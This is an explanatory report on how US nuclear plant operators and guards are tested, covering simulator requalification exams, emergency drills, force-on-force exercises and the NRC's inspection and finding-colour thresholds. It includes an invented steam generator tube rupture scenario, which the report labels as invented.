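# Verifying operator competence through requalification exams, unannounced drills and force-on-force tests

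## What these tests check and who runs them

A nuclear power plant in the United States has licensed operators in its control room, armed guards, and a wider group of staff on call for emergencies. Examinations on a control-room simulator, emergency drills and mock armed attacks test whether these people could handle an accident or a real attack. The company that holds the plant's licence (the licensee) runs many of these tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civilian nuclear plants, runs others and inspects how well the licensee runs its own.

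The tests exist because attendance records can't show whether operators are competent. A roster or a badge log can prove that a crew was in the control room, but not that the crew could recognise a leak despite misleading instrument readings. American regulators learned this from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators were at their controls throughout but misread what the plant was doing.

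### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, and without that water the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut while cooling water escaped through it as steam.

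The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure, also misled the operators. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal running, so they took a high level in the pressurizer to mean that water covered the core. To keep the pressurizer from filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating because the pressure had fallen. Both actions were sensible for a full circuit, but this one was leaking. Cutting back the water left the core short of coolant, and switching off the pumps stopped the remaining coolant from circulating, so the core overheated and partly melted.

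The control room was staffed that morning. It would be unfair to blame only the operators, since the NRC attributes the accident to a combination of personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures, and plants afterwards got better instruments as well as better training. The misleading panel is the hard part for anyone designing a test, because the operators lacked skill in diagnosis. They needed to work out from the readings that still made sense that one of the others had to be wrong. A written exam can include questions about this, but in a simulator a crew has to do it. An instructor can stop the feedwater, jam a valve open, falsify its indicator and watch how the crew responds, with no reactor at risk.

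The regulator's action plan after the accident also included a task on simulators. The NRC describes its aims as realistic training in which several failures and errors combine, and better diagnosis of them by operators. Turning those aims into a testing rule took eight years. Until 1987 the NRC held that simulator experience was not necessarily equivalent to experience on a real plant. Industry and the public agreed, the NRC notes, because the technology was uncertain and few simulators copied a specific plant. In 1987 the Commission changed the rule so that every operating test, the practical part of an operator's examination, had to include both a walk through the plant and a session on a simulator. Either the NRC had to approve the simulator or the licensee had to certify that it matched the plant. According to the NRC, the same amendment formalised a requirement that applicants for a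 licence carry out five significant changes of reactivity or power on the actual reactor.

The events of 1979 still have their place in the training rules. Under the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, the government's online text of the operator-licensing regulations, current to 6 August 2026, the standard list of events that operators must practise every year includes:

- loss of feedwater, both normal and emergency;
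- loss of coolant through large and small leaks, including working out the leak rate;
- the response when reactor coolant reaches saturation, the point at which it boils at its current pressure.

A licensee may, with the NRC's approval, replace the list with a programme based on a "systems approach to training". In this approach, trainers analyse the job, derive objectives from it, test whether people have mastered them and revise the training based on the results.

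### Who is on shift, and what falls to each

A reactor operator works the controls. A senior reactor operator directs the reactor operators and may also work the controls. The two roles divide each critical task, an action that someone must take correctly and in time to protect the plant or the public. The senior reactor operator must diagnose the problem and choose a response, which the reactor operator then carries out, reporting how the plant responds. At Three Mile Island, the critical tasks would have been to isolate the stuck valve and to leave the emergency cooling running.

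Their licences show the difference between presence and performance within a few paragraphs of the same regulation. To keep a licence active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, which comes to 56 or 60 hours. Someone who falls short must put in 40 hours under the direction of another operator, including a complete tour of the plant and the shift handovers, before resuming duty. Those conditions count time. An operator can meet them in a quarter when nothing goes wrong, and nearly every quarter is like that. The requalification rule, section 55.59, asks for something else: each operator must pass a written examination and a yearly operating test that includes demonstrating the ability to perform the necessary actions. (Readers who go to the regulation itself should know that it uses "licensee" for the individual operator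 and "facility licensee" for the company.)

Guards have the narrower job of defending the plant against the design basis threat, the set of adversary characteristics, equipment and tactics that the plant is legally required to defend against. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines a target set as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose complete loss would probably lead to significant core damage or the exposure of spent fuel. The guards' critical task is to stop attackers before they disable every element of such a set. A target set can include operator actions, so if a plant counts on someone reaching a valve and turning it by hand, the guards have to protect that person's chance of getting there.

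The emergency response organization classifies the emergency, notifies the authorities and recommends protective measures for the public, such as evacuation. An error in these tasks can do harm even if the operators are handling the reactor well. In the first minutes, most of this work falls to the senior reactor operator in charge of the shift, because the others have yet to arrive. The senior operator may then be diagnosing the plant while deciding what to tell the county.

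### The regulator, the licensee and the industry's own body

The licensee is primarily responsible for all of these people. It trains and pays them, and grades much of their testing. The NRC checks the licensee's work. At least two resident inspectors live near each plant and watch its daily operation, and specialist teams visit to examine particular subjects. They usually inspect operator requalification every other year, according to the NRC's *Oversight Program* page, last reviewed in February 2026.

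After the 1979 accident, the industry founded a third body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to police itself. It accredits the plants' training programmes but cannot grant or revoke a licence.

The NRC's system for judging plants is the Reactor Oversight Process. It works from two inputs: performance indicators, which are figures that licensees report every quarter, and findings, which inspectors make. A finding starts with a performance deficiency, meaning that the licensee failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards, and that it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. The NRC then gives the finding a colour:

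- Green: very low safety or security significance
- White: low to moderate
- Yellow: substantial
- Red: high

After a Green security finding, the licensee corrects the problem and the NRC takes no further action. Findings of White or above bring extra attention under the agency's action matrix, which bases the response on the number and colour of findings and indicators. Responses can range from supplemental inspections to an order to shut the plant down. For security findings above Green, the NRC discloses that one exists but withholds the details to avoid revealing a weakness to attackers.

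Nearly all security findings are Green. Inspectors made 61 security findings at power plants in 2025; 57 were Green and none was White, Yellow or Red. They treated the other four as violations under a separate scale of severity levels. Forty-one of the findings concerned cybersecurity, and none concerned security training.

A team can fail a test outright and the result can still be a Green finding, because the colour grades the significance of the deficiency behind the failure. Mock attacks are the clearest example. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC judged eight of these exercises ineffective, meaning that the licensee had not shown that it could carry out its protective strategy as its approved plans require, and each of the eight led to a Green finding.

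Deficiencies in operator requalification have their own version of the grading procedure. In these cases the NRC can act against individuals as well as the company. The actions it lists are notices of violation, fines, and orders that modify, suspend or revoke a licence.

The oversight process changed in 2026. The Commission approved revisions that reduce direct effort in the baseline inspection programme by 38 percent. The NRC says the programme will still cover every area that inspectors now examine. Most of the changes were due to take effect on 1 July 2026. The two-year interval for requalification inspections comes from a page that predates these changes, so it is worth confirming with the NRC before planning around it.

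### The three tests side by side

| | Simulator examination | Emergency drill | Force-on-force exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes it | Reactor operators and senior reactor operators | The emergency response organization; state and local agencies join some drills | The plant's guards |
| What it tests | Diagnosing and controlling abnormal and emergency conditions | Classifying an emergency, notifying authorities, recommending protection for the public | Stopping a mock adversary force before it disables a target set |
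| How often | Every year, with a written examination in each requalification programme of at most 24 months | Several times a year | Every three years at each plant, normally two exercises per inspection |
| Notice | The licensee schedules it; section 55.59 does not call for surprise | Announced or unannounced | The licensee knows in advance |
| Who marks | The licensee, under a programme that the NRC has approved; the NRC may give the examination itself | The licensee; federal agencies take part in drills with state and local agencies | The NRC, which plans to move to observing a single licensee-run exercise after the 2026–2028 cycle |

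Some entries are better supported than others. The simulator examination entries follow the regulation as it stood in August 2026. "Several times a year" comes from a general description of drills on a page the NRC last reviewed in October 2025, and it covers both small practice drills and large exercises. The force-on-force column describes the programme as the NRC ran it in 2025.

A licensee knows about a mock attack beforehand because the exercise requires preparation. Inspectors first visit to walk the site and go through attack scenarios on a mock-up of the plant. On the day, the licensee needs two complete guard forces, one to take part and one to keep protecting the plant against real attackers. A surprise exercise on that scale would be hard to arrange and possibly dangerous. The guards who take part are chosen for the exercise and are not protecting the plant at the time, so it tests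 the protective strategy and those guards, and only indirectly the guards on duty on other nights.

Who marks a test matters as much as how much notice people get. In the yearly operator test, the licensee ordinarily decides whether its own operators have passed, and it needs them to pass. The results may still be right, and the licensee also has strong reasons to want competent operators. But for assurance, the NRC relies largely on inspecting the licensee's work as examiner. When an operator applies to renew a six-year licence, the NRC may even accept the employer's certificate as evidence that the operator has done the job competently and safely.

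### Two questions

Can the staff perform the critical actions? And if they can, does that show that people, and not automation, hold control of the facility?

The three tests measure performance by sampling. They use a few scenarios to represent all the emergencies a plant might face, and they use how a few people perform on a given day to judge how the same people would perform at other times, such as four in the morning. How much a pass shows about performance in a real emergency depends on how well the sample was chosen, how much the people knew beforehand and who graded them.

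These tests bear on the question about control, though nobody designed them to answer it. The standard practice list includes controlling feedwater by hand during startup and shutdown, making large power changes with the control rods in manual, and coping with the malfunction of an automatic system that affects reactivity. These are cases of manual takeover, in which people assume a function that automation normally performs. A crew that manages them has shown that it can take over when an examiner arranges for the automation to fail. That is weaker than showing that the crew makes the decisions during routine operation. Long reliance on automation may also erode the skill being tested.

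Operators can also have control without competence. At Three Mile Island, they had the authority and the means to cut back the emergency cooling, and the core melted partly because they did.

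## Writing and running the simulator examination

Under section 55.59, a new requalification programme must start promptly when the last one ends, so an operator is nearly always partway through one. A programme may last up to 24 months. Licensees usually hold one operating test near the middle and another near the end, together with the written paper, according to the NRC's inspection procedure, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). The regulation calls the operating test "annual", which the NRC reads as at least once per calendar year. An operator could therefore take one test in January and the next in December of the following year, though the usual schedule keeps them about twelve months apart. Different crews train and sit the examination in different weeks, so training staff have to write several versions.

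Between tests, operators attend lectures and practise on the controls. The eCFR requires them to practise some events every year and 15 others every two years, including a mispositioned control rod, a break in a main steam line and a failed nuclear instrument. Operators may use the simulator for anything they don't do on the plant itself, and senior reactor operators get credit for directing the work.

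The rules for the examination depend on who gives it. Ordinarily the licensee writes and marks it under its own approved programme, and NRC inspectors compare the result with a checklist. When the NRC gives the examination itself, its examiners follow NUREG-1021, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*. The pass marks below are for NRC-run examinations and come from Revision 12, published in September 2021, which was still the newest version on the NRC's NUREG-1021 web page in April 2025. Anyone preparing a test at a particular plant also needs that plant's programme.

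### Deciding what to test

Most of the examination's content comes from the systems approach to training, which has five elements: job analysis, objectives, training, testing and revision. Inspectors look closely at revision, in which the licensee changes its training based on how operators perform on the job. They select significant errors that operators made in the real control room and check whether the licensee reconsidered its training afterwards, including some cases where it decided no extra training was needed.

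The job analysis is used alongside a catalogue of knowledge and abilities that the NRC publishes for each type of reactor. An entry might be the ability to calculate shutdown margin (how far the reactor is from sustaining a chain reaction). Each entry has an importance rating, and examiners generally want items rated 3.0 or higher.

A sample plan spreads the examination across the topics of the latest training cycle. Up to a fifth of the written questions may come from outside the plan, and examiners look for a similar share of individual tasks that the latest training did not cover. The NRC's reason is that operators should be able to show certain skills even if they have not practised them recently.

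Scenario authors also consult the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of which accident sequences contribute most to the chance of core damage. But if analysts assume that operators will almost always perform an action correctly, the sequence that depends on it looks unlikely, and the action drops off the list of those that matter for risk. The NRC tells authors to look for these actions in particular, because the low risk figure may depend on an assumption about operators that only a test can check.

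### What makes an action a critical task

Operators can do many things imperfectly in a scenario without failing. Critical tasks carry most of the weight, so the author has to choose them with care. Under the NRC's criteria an action qualifies if it directly restores a safety function, if the emergency procedures call for it and the overall response depends on it, or if it prevents a further challenge to plant safety. The author must also supply four things:

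- a cue, such as an alarm or a procedure step, that marks when to act;
- feedback, so that at least one member of the crew can see the effect of acting or of failing to act;
- a success path, meaning that the task is possible with the equipment that still works;
- a measurable standard, made up of an observable action and a limit past which the crew has failed.

Limits are easy to get wrong. The NRC gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. It has no lower bound, so an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it. The NRC prefers limits that come from the plant: the point where a safety function is severely challenged or lost, the point where the crew must switch to a different strategy, a time assumed in the plant's safety analysis, or a safety limit in the technical specifications (the operating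 limits attached to the plant's licence). If none of these is available, the chief examiner and the licensee may agree on a parameter value or a "reasonable" time, which leaves more room for argument.

These conditions exclude some things that matter. Classifying an emergency has a cue, a right answer and a deadline, but it can't be a critical task because nothing on the panels changes when an operator gets it wrong. Requalification scenarios must still make the crew use the emergency plan, and examiners can test classification separately. "Understanding" a plant response is also excluded because nobody can observe it, even though understanding was what failed at Three Mile Island. An examiner has to infer it from what the crew does or from questions afterwards.

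Taking manual control of an automatic safety system counts as a critical task only if the automatic start has failed. A crew can therefore pass every critical task without taking over a safety system that was working properly.

Crews can also create critical tasks through their own mistakes. For instance, if operators needlessly cause conditions that call for a higher emergency classification, the examiners may add a critical task after the scenario ends. The added task counts even if the crew later corrects the problem.

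Much of this method dates from Revision 12. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021) listed critical tasks and the grading of deficiencies among the revision's improvements to the simulator test. Examiners and licensees evidently found the method not entirely clear, since the NRC added five questions and answers on critical tasks in October 2022, drawn from the first months of use. The NRC plans to keep collecting data on parts of the revision through 2027.

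### Building a scenario

The exam author starts with objectives and then sets the plant's initial state, which should look like an ordinary working day. Some equipment may be out of service and maintenance may be under way, whether or not these conditions affect later events. The author then plans a chain of events and writes down what triggers each one, what the operators will see, what each of them should do and when the event is over. The evaluator's sheet should name the steps and, where possible, the values, because "Performs actions in accordance with the procedure" is too vague.

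Evaluators learn more from gradual faults than from sudden ones. When a pipe breaks suddenly, operators may have little to do at first except watch, whereas a small leak shows whether they notice it, track it and allow for it in their next decisions. But if every small steam generator leak becomes a large one, crews will learn to prepare for the large leak as soon as they see the small one. The NRC tells exam writers to vary these precursors.

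Malfunctions that come too close together hide one another, but long gaps between them also cause stress, because operators in an examination expect something to happen. It is often better to trigger the next malfunction when the plant reaches a certain reading or an operator takes a certain action than at a set time.

The NRC has target ranges for the size of a scenario, and inspectors apply a set of minimums to the ones that licensees write:

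| | NRC-run: one scenario | NRC-run: set of two | Licensee's own: minimum per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total malfunctions | 5–8 | 10–14 | 5 |
| Malfunctions after emergency procedures begin | 1–4 | 3–6 | 1 |
| Abnormal events | 2–3 | 4–5 | 2 |
| Major transients | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1 |
| Emergency procedures used after the first | 1–3 | 3–5 | 1 |
| Crew critical tasks | 2–5 | 4–8 | 2 |

A major transient is an event, such as a loss of coolant, that significantly affects safety and sets off a protective system. NRC-run scenarios usually last 45 to 60 minutes, and crews spend 40 to 70 percent of that time in the emergency procedures. The ranges are guides, and two scenarios with identical counts can differ greatly in difficulty, which depends mostly on how much analysis the scenario requires and how many actions the crew must take.

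Before the examination, the team runs the scenario in real time to make sure that it works.

### Running and marking it

On exam day, the evaluators brief the crew, who then take over the simulated plant as they would at a shift change. A simulator operator triggers the malfunctions while the evaluators record who did what and when. Nobody on the examination team may change the sequence of events once the scenario is running. If the simulator does not work properly, the team decides afterwards whether it saw enough to evaluate the crew. If not, it can run another scenario.

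The evaluators begin the critique by asking the crew factual questions about anything unexpected. They then release the crew members, who may now discuss the scenario with each other. In an NRC-run examination, the NRC's examiners and the licensee's evaluators compare observations and review the critical tasks, because events may have invalidated one or created a new one. After the last scenario, each side fills in the grading form independently.

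The form grades the crew on competencies. When NRC inspectors watch a licensee's own test, they look at how the crew:

- interprets, verifies and prioritises alarms;
- uses procedures and works the controls;
- communicates and works as a group;
- takes timely action in the safe direction.

They also assess how well the shift supervisor oversees and directs the crew.

Each competency on the NRC's form has several rating factors, with descriptions of the behaviour that earns each score. The failing score is 1, and examiners must link it to at least one critical task.

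A crew fails if it scores 1 on any two factors within one competency. It can also fail on a single 1 if the examination team judges that the deficiency jeopardised the plant or had a significant safety impact on the public. NRC management makes the final decision in that case. Missing a critical task therefore doesn't fail a crew automatically. If one operator makes an error and another corrects it in time, the crew has still performed the task.

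### A worked example: a steam generator tube rupture

In a pressurized-water reactor, coolant from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes inside each steam generator and boils the water around them. The coolant is at much higher pressure than that water, so if a tube breaks, radioactive coolant pours into the steam side, where relief valves can release it to the open air.

After a steam generator tube rupture, the crew has to find and isolate the damaged generator, cool the reactor with the others, and then lower the reactor's pressure until the leak stops. At the right moment, it also has to shut off the emergency injection pumps, which force water into the reactor when pressure drops. If they keep running, they fill the damaged generator through the broken tube. At Three Mile Island, however, operators cut back the emergency water and the core melted. An operator who memorises whether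 to stop the water or keep it running, without learning to diagnose the accident, will get one of the two accidents wrong.

The following scenario is an invented example set at an imaginary plant with four steam generators, A to D. Its times, limits and marks are also invented, but the scenario fits the NRC's ranges.

The plant is at full power, with one auxiliary feedwater pump out of service for maintenance. At minute 4 a pressure instrument fails high. The control system opens spray valves, which lower the real pressure, so the reactor operator must notice that the other instruments read lower and close the valves by hand. The senior reactor operator looks up what the technical specifications require for a failed instrument. At minute 12 the feedwater controller for steam generator C fails, and an operator takes manual control. At minute 18 a small tube leak begins in steam generator B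 and sets off a radiation alarm. The crew estimates the leak rate and starts to reduce power.

At minute 25 the leak becomes a rupture. Pressure falls quickly, and the crew shuts down the reactor at minute 26. Emergency injection fails to start automatically. When the crew tries to isolate generator B, the main valve on its steam line sticks open, so the operators have to close the valves on the other three steam lines and release steam from those generators through their relief valves. The scenario ends at about minute 70, when the leak has stopped or the outcome is clear. That is longer than usual, but the NRC allows one scenario of a pair to approach 90 minutes.

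| Critical task | Cue | Limit | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the emergency injection by hand | Pressure is below the automatic start point and the pumps are idle | Before leaving the first emergency procedure | Met, minute 27 | Met, minute 29 |
| Isolate generator B | B's level keeps rising with little feedwater going in; radiation alarm on its steam line | 15 minutes after shutdown (minute 41) | Met, minute 36 | Missed, done at minute 48 |
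| Cool the reactor with the intact generators | Procedure step giving a target temperature | Before conditions force a switch to a contingency procedure | Met, minute 48 | Met, minute 62 |
| Lower reactor pressure and stop the injection | Target temperature reached; later, conditions for stopping the pumps met | Before generator B fills with water | Met, minute 61 | Missed, B full at minute 66 |

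Each task gives the crew feedback. For example, injection flow appears when the pumps start, and the level in generator B steadies once the pressure is equal on both sides of the broken tube.

An operator on the first crew reaches for generator A's feedwater valve instead of B's, and a colleague checking his actions stops him. The evaluators note the slip for later training. They give no rating factor a 1, and the crew passes.

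The second crew has been struggling with generator C since its controller failed. When the levels start to diverge after the shutdown, the senior reactor operator assumes C is the damaged one and has it isolated. A reactor operator reads out the radiation alarm on B's steam line, but nobody responds. By the time the crew corrects the mistake, feedwater has added to the water leaking into B, and the generator fills before the injection stops. The evaluators give the crew a 1 for interpreting alarms and a 1 for checking readings against each other. Both factors belong to the diagnosis competency, so the crew fails.

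The scenario's author should expect a complaint that the earlier fault in C was misleading. The NRC warns against letting one event fully mask another, but here the radiation alarm pointed to B throughout, so a competent crew had enough information to identify B. The complaint would be much stronger if the author had also disabled that alarm.

The senior reactor operator's individual result is still undecided. NRC examiners may not give an individual a score of 1 based on simulator performance alone, so they ask follow-up questions, such as what it means when a steam generator's water level rises with almost no feedwater going in. If his answers show the same gap in knowledge, he can fail individually, under the same thresholds as a crew. If the questions don't settle his result, the team can give him another scenario or an individual task. The reactor operator who read out the alarm is still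 part of the failed crew, though she may have no personal deficiency to follow up.

### Individual tasks

The operating test also includes job performance measures, in which an operator carries out one task alone in front of an evaluator. In an NRC-run examination, each operator does five of these tasks in about two hours, at least two in the simulator or control room and at least two out in the plant. An operator must complete every critical step to pass a task, and must pass four of the five tasks.

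A task might require the operator to start an auxiliary feedwater pump at the pump itself after the plant has lost all other feedwater. The evaluator describes the conditions and tells the operator to begin. Because the real plant is running, the operator doesn't touch the equipment. He points to each valve and switch and says what he would do with it, and the evaluator tells him what would happen. Partway through, the evaluator might report that the pump has tripped. The operator then has to find another way to get water flowing, which makes this an "alternate path" task. Inspectors expect at least two of the five tasks in a licensee's test to be alternate path tasks, because a task that goes as planned mostly shows that the operator can follow a list of steps.

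An operator who exceeds the time limit on a time-critical task fails it, however well he does the rest. The evaluator tells him that the task is time-critical but not what the limit is, because knowing it might make him more tense as it approached.

A draft of Revision 12 would have required at least two critical steps in each task. The Comanche Peak plant in Texas objected that some vital tasks have only one. After a small loss of coolant, for example, the operator may only need to stop the reactor coolant pumps, and the rule could have excluded that task from the examination. Under the final standard for NRC-run requalification, a task has several steps, but one critical step is enough.

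### The written paper

The NRC's written requalification exam lasts three hours, with 30 to 40 questions and a pass mark of 80 percent. For the first part, examiners freeze the simulator partway through an event, and operators answer from what the panels show. The second part covers procedures and administrative limits. Operators may use the documents they would have in the control room.

Examiners can't simply ask for a fact when operators have the documents to hand. The NRC rejects a question about the setpoint of an alarm, for example, because anyone can look it up. It accepts one about how long the crew has before it must switch the emergency pumps to another source of water. To answer, an operator has to read the flows and the tank level from the panels, choose the right procedure and use the right graph. The time limit also matters, because weaker operators tend to spend too long searching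 the references. Novelty matters too, because a question tests only memory once operators have seen it and rehearsed the answer.

The 80 percent applies to both parts of the written test together. On a paper with 20 one-point questions in each part, an operator could get every procedure question right, miss eight of the 20 on plant systems, and still pass. But a good written score cannot make up for a failed simulator test, because an operator has to pass every test in the examination.

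### Failure, retraining and retest

Under the regulation, if an operator does not meet the requalification requirements, the Commission "may require" more training, and evidence of it, before the operator returns to licensed duties. Under the NRC's stricter standards for its own examinations, every member of a crew that fails, including the reactor operator in the example who spotted the alarm, is expected to have remedial training and pass a re-evaluation before returning to those duties. The licensee does the retraining. The NRC must also re-evaluate anyone who fails an examination it runs, alone or with a crew, before it will renew their licence. High failure rates can count against the licensee.

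Inspectors check that a licensee's retest is as demanding as the part of the exam the operator failed. A written retest needs at least 30 questions, a retest on individual tasks needs five tasks, and a simulator retest needs two full scenarios. If one person failed during a crew's scenario, a retest on individual tasks may sometimes be enough.

The retest must not repeat any item exactly, and fewer than half of its items can have appeared earlier in the training cycle. Each scenario event must change enough to require a different course of action. Moving the rupture from generator B to generator D would hardly qualify, because the crew would take the same steps with different valves.

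### Keeping the simulator true to the plant

The examination depends on the simulator behaving like the plant. Under Section 55.46, a simulator that copies a specific plant must respond as that plant would to the operators' actions and to the normal, transient and accident conditions it is designed to reproduce. The licensee must keep testing the simulator for as long as it is in use, correct discrepancies and let the NRC see any failures it has not yet fixed.

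Simulator tests compare the simulator with data from the real plant, or with "best-estimate" data where the plant has none. There is no plant data for most severe accidents, so the simulator can only be as accurate there as the calculations behind it. NRC inspectors watch how the simulator behaves during an examination and sample the records of tests, modifications and repairs. They also check which edition of ANSI/ANS-3.5, the industry's simulator standard, the licensee has committed to, since plants don't all use the same one.

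Simulator accuracy matters more now than in 1987, when applicants had to make their five significant changes of reactivity or power on the actual reactor. Licensees may now use a suitable simulator for these changes, so an applicant's first experience of changing reactor power may be on a computer model.

The NRC calls practice that teaches people something false about the plant "negative training." Suppose a simulator always showed the pressurizer level falling when the reactor lost coolant, even with a relief valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer. Crews would learn that a high level means a full reactor, which is what the operators at Three Mile Island believed. Timing errors could also do harm. If generator B filled more slowly in the simulator than in the plant, crews would learn to respond too slowly to a real rupture.

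The NRC forbids scenario writers from altering the simulator's model for effect, for example by raising the heat left in the core after shutdown to make an accident more severe. They may make an indicator fail, because real indicators do. They may also speed up a slow event or skip forward in time, but the crew must know that this can happen. Otherwise the operators may waste time working out why the readings look wrong, or come away with a false idea of how fast the plant changes.

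Negative training is hard to catch through the examination because a crew that has learned the wrong response from a faulty simulator will take its test on the same simulator, where that response works.

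## How the regulator judges a plant's own examinations

Since the NRC stopped routinely giving requalification examinations in 1994, its inspectors have had to judge whether the operators are competent and whether the licensee would notice if they weren't. They can't judge this from the pass rate alone, because a plant where everyone passes may have excellent operators or an easy test.

Inspectors work from Inspection Procedure 71111.11. The version that took effect on 1 January 2025 has four parts, and the NRC budgets hours for each:

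| Activity | How often | Hours | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching operators in the real control room | Four times a year | 16 a year | Resident inspectors |
| Watching training or examinations | Four times a year | 16 a year | Resident inspectors |
| Collecting examination results | Once a year | About 2 | A regional examiner, from the office |
| Inspecting the whole requalification programme | Every two years | 96, give or take 15 | At least two inspectors, including an examiner qualified on that make of reactor |

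That averages about 82 hours a year at a typical site.

For the control-room observations, inspectors pick busy or risky periods, such as a startup or a large change in power. They attend the briefing beforehand and then watch in silence unless they see a significant safety concern. This is the only part of the procedure devoted to watching operators run the actual reactor.

The NRC's two-yearly inspection includes about a week on site. The NRC announces the visit in advance and prefers a week near the end of the programme, when the licensee is giving both the operating test and the written paper. Advance notice is hard to avoid because the inspectors need to see a test in progress and read the papers beforehand. The licensee's evaluators therefore know when the NRC will be watching, and they are probably at their most careful that week.

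### What the inspectors compare

During a scenario, the inspectors watch both the crew and the evaluators. They note the crew's errors, then observe the critique and grading to see which ones the evaluators caught. On a checklist, they mark whether they agree with every pass and fail they saw. In the invented tube rupture, the second crew isolated the damaged steam generator seven minutes late. If the evaluators had overlooked the time limit and passed the crew, the inspectors would have recorded a disagreement.

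Inspectors also look for mistakes by the people running the exam, such as setting up the simulator wrongly or asking a question that gives away the answer.

The inspectors then check the quality of the test itself, reviewing at least one complete written paper, ten individual tasks and four scenarios. They mark each item as flawed or not flawed:

- A written question is flawed if it is far too easy or too hard, if an operator can simply look up the answer, or if it has no single correct answer.
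- An individual task is flawed if it lacks clear cues, standards or a time limit. A task with one simple step is probably too easy, and one with more than 30 steps is probably too hard.
- A scenario event is flawed if the evaluator's sheet has no adequate standard for it, or if the author has wrongly labelled it as critical or as not critical.

Inspectors also count missing material as flawed. Suppose four scenarios contain 32 events and five are flawed, an acceptable rate of 16 percent. If one scenario also has only three malfunctions instead of the minimum five, the inspectors add two flawed events, and the rate rises to 21 percent, just over the 20 percent limit.

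If inspectors find problems with an exam, they may discuss them with the licensee, but they are not allowed to suggest changes to the questions or the schedule. They could therefore observe an exam that they already consider flawed.

### From a failure rate to a colour

After each examination cycle, the regional examiner works out two failure rates. The individual rate is the share of operators who failed any part of the examination, and the crew rate is the share of crews that failed on the simulator. In the tube rupture example, the crew's failure would count in the crew rate, but the reactor operator who correctly read out the radiation alarm would not count as a failure in the individual rate.

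If either failure rate exceeds 20 percent, the NRC treats it as a performance deficiency, though typically not as a violation of its rules. Inspectors then use the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2019) to assign the finding a colour. A rate above 40 percent is White and a lower rate is Green. A failure rate alone can't produce a Yellow or Red finding, even if every crew fails. The same 40 percent threshold applies to the share of written questions, tasks and scenario events that are flawed.

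The 20 and 40 percent thresholds are based on expert judgement, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025). The 20 percent threshold is meant to keep isolated problems out of inspection reports. The upper threshold is set at double that so that only widespread problems lead to a supplemental inspection. The NRC says the thresholds have worked appropriately in practice but gives no figures. To assess an actual operator error in the plant, it prefers other methods, which can estimate the change in the chance of core damage.

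Grading examination results is justified only if operators' performance in the simulator is linked to their performance in the plant. In an earlier edition of the *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2011), NRC staff took the position that performance in the plant can be inferred from examinations that licensees run, much as equipment is judged partly by its routine tests. An obvious weakness of this comparison is that crews, unlike equipment, prepare for their tests.

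Some findings are Green regardless of the numbers, including those about how the licensee ran the operating test. Errors that evaluators missed fall into this category on the checklist. The NRC rates these findings Green because they have not led to actual operator errors in the plant or disqualified many operators from standing watch. This record is reassuring about ordinary operation, but severe emergencies are so rare that a wrongly passed crew could work for years without facing one.

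The NRC used to treat exam grading mistakes more seriously. Its *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2005) rated passing a crew that should have failed as a White finding. It rated the same mistake with a single operator lower, as Green, because the rest of the crew would probably prevent or limit the harm from one person's error.

### Six crews under two rules

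The 2005 rule also had a stricter scale for crew failures. A failure rate below 20 percent produced no finding, 20 to 33 percent was Green, above 33 and up to 50 percent was White, and above 50 percent was Yellow. The NRC rewrote the process in December 2011 and simplified how it treated examination results. The table compares the 2005 rule with the 2019 one.

| Crews that fail | Failure rate | 2005 rule | 2019 rule |
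|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 17% | No finding | No finding |
| 2 of 6 | 33% | Green | Green |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | White | White |
| 4 of 6 | 67% | Yellow | White |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | White | Green |
| 3 of 8 | 38% | White | Green |

At a plant that tests six crews, two failures lead to a Green finding under both rules, and the licensee deals with the problem itself. A third failure leads to a White finding under both rules, which brings a supplemental inspection. One crew's result can therefore decide whether the NRC sends more inspectors. A plant with six crews can't have a failure rate between 33 and 50 percent, so raising the White threshold from 33 to 40 percent made no difference there, but it did at plants with five or eight crews.

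Even with two failures out of six, the two rules can give different results the following year. Under the 2005 rule, a second consecutive Green result became White, on the grounds that the licensee's corrections had evidently not worked, but the 2019 rule has no such step.

The older rule was also stricter about failed crews that went back on shift before they had retrained and passed a retest. One such crew meant at least a White finding, and the finding was Red if more than half the crews had failed. By 2025, findings about retraining and retests were Green, although the NRC can take separate enforcement action if an operator has not met the conditions of a licence.

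The rule for individual operators changed more. In 2005, a plant received a White finding if fewer than 75 percent of its operators passed every part of the examination. For a plant with 50 operators, that meant 13 failures, compared with 21 under the 2019 rule.

The newer process is simpler than the old one and more lenient on nearly every point where they differ. In the 2025 technical basis, the NRC defends its current thresholds but doesn't explain why it dropped Yellow findings or the escalation for repeated failures.

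### When the NRC looks further

Some results call for more than a colour. The 2025 inspection procedure describes three further steps that regional managers should consider, with examples of what might prompt them:

| Further step | What may prompt it |
|---|---|
| Watching more crews | A crew fails a scenario in front of the inspectors |
| A wider inspection of training | A failure rate of 50 percent or more; serious operator errors in the plant caused by poor requalification training; signs that the systems approach to training has broken down |
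| An examination run by the NRC | White findings on the quality of both the written paper and the operating test; an actual compromise of an examination |

Allegations about operators or their training can also prompt any of the three. Before starting a wider inspection or giving its own examination, the region must consult the NRC's operator licensing office and get the regional administrator's agreement.

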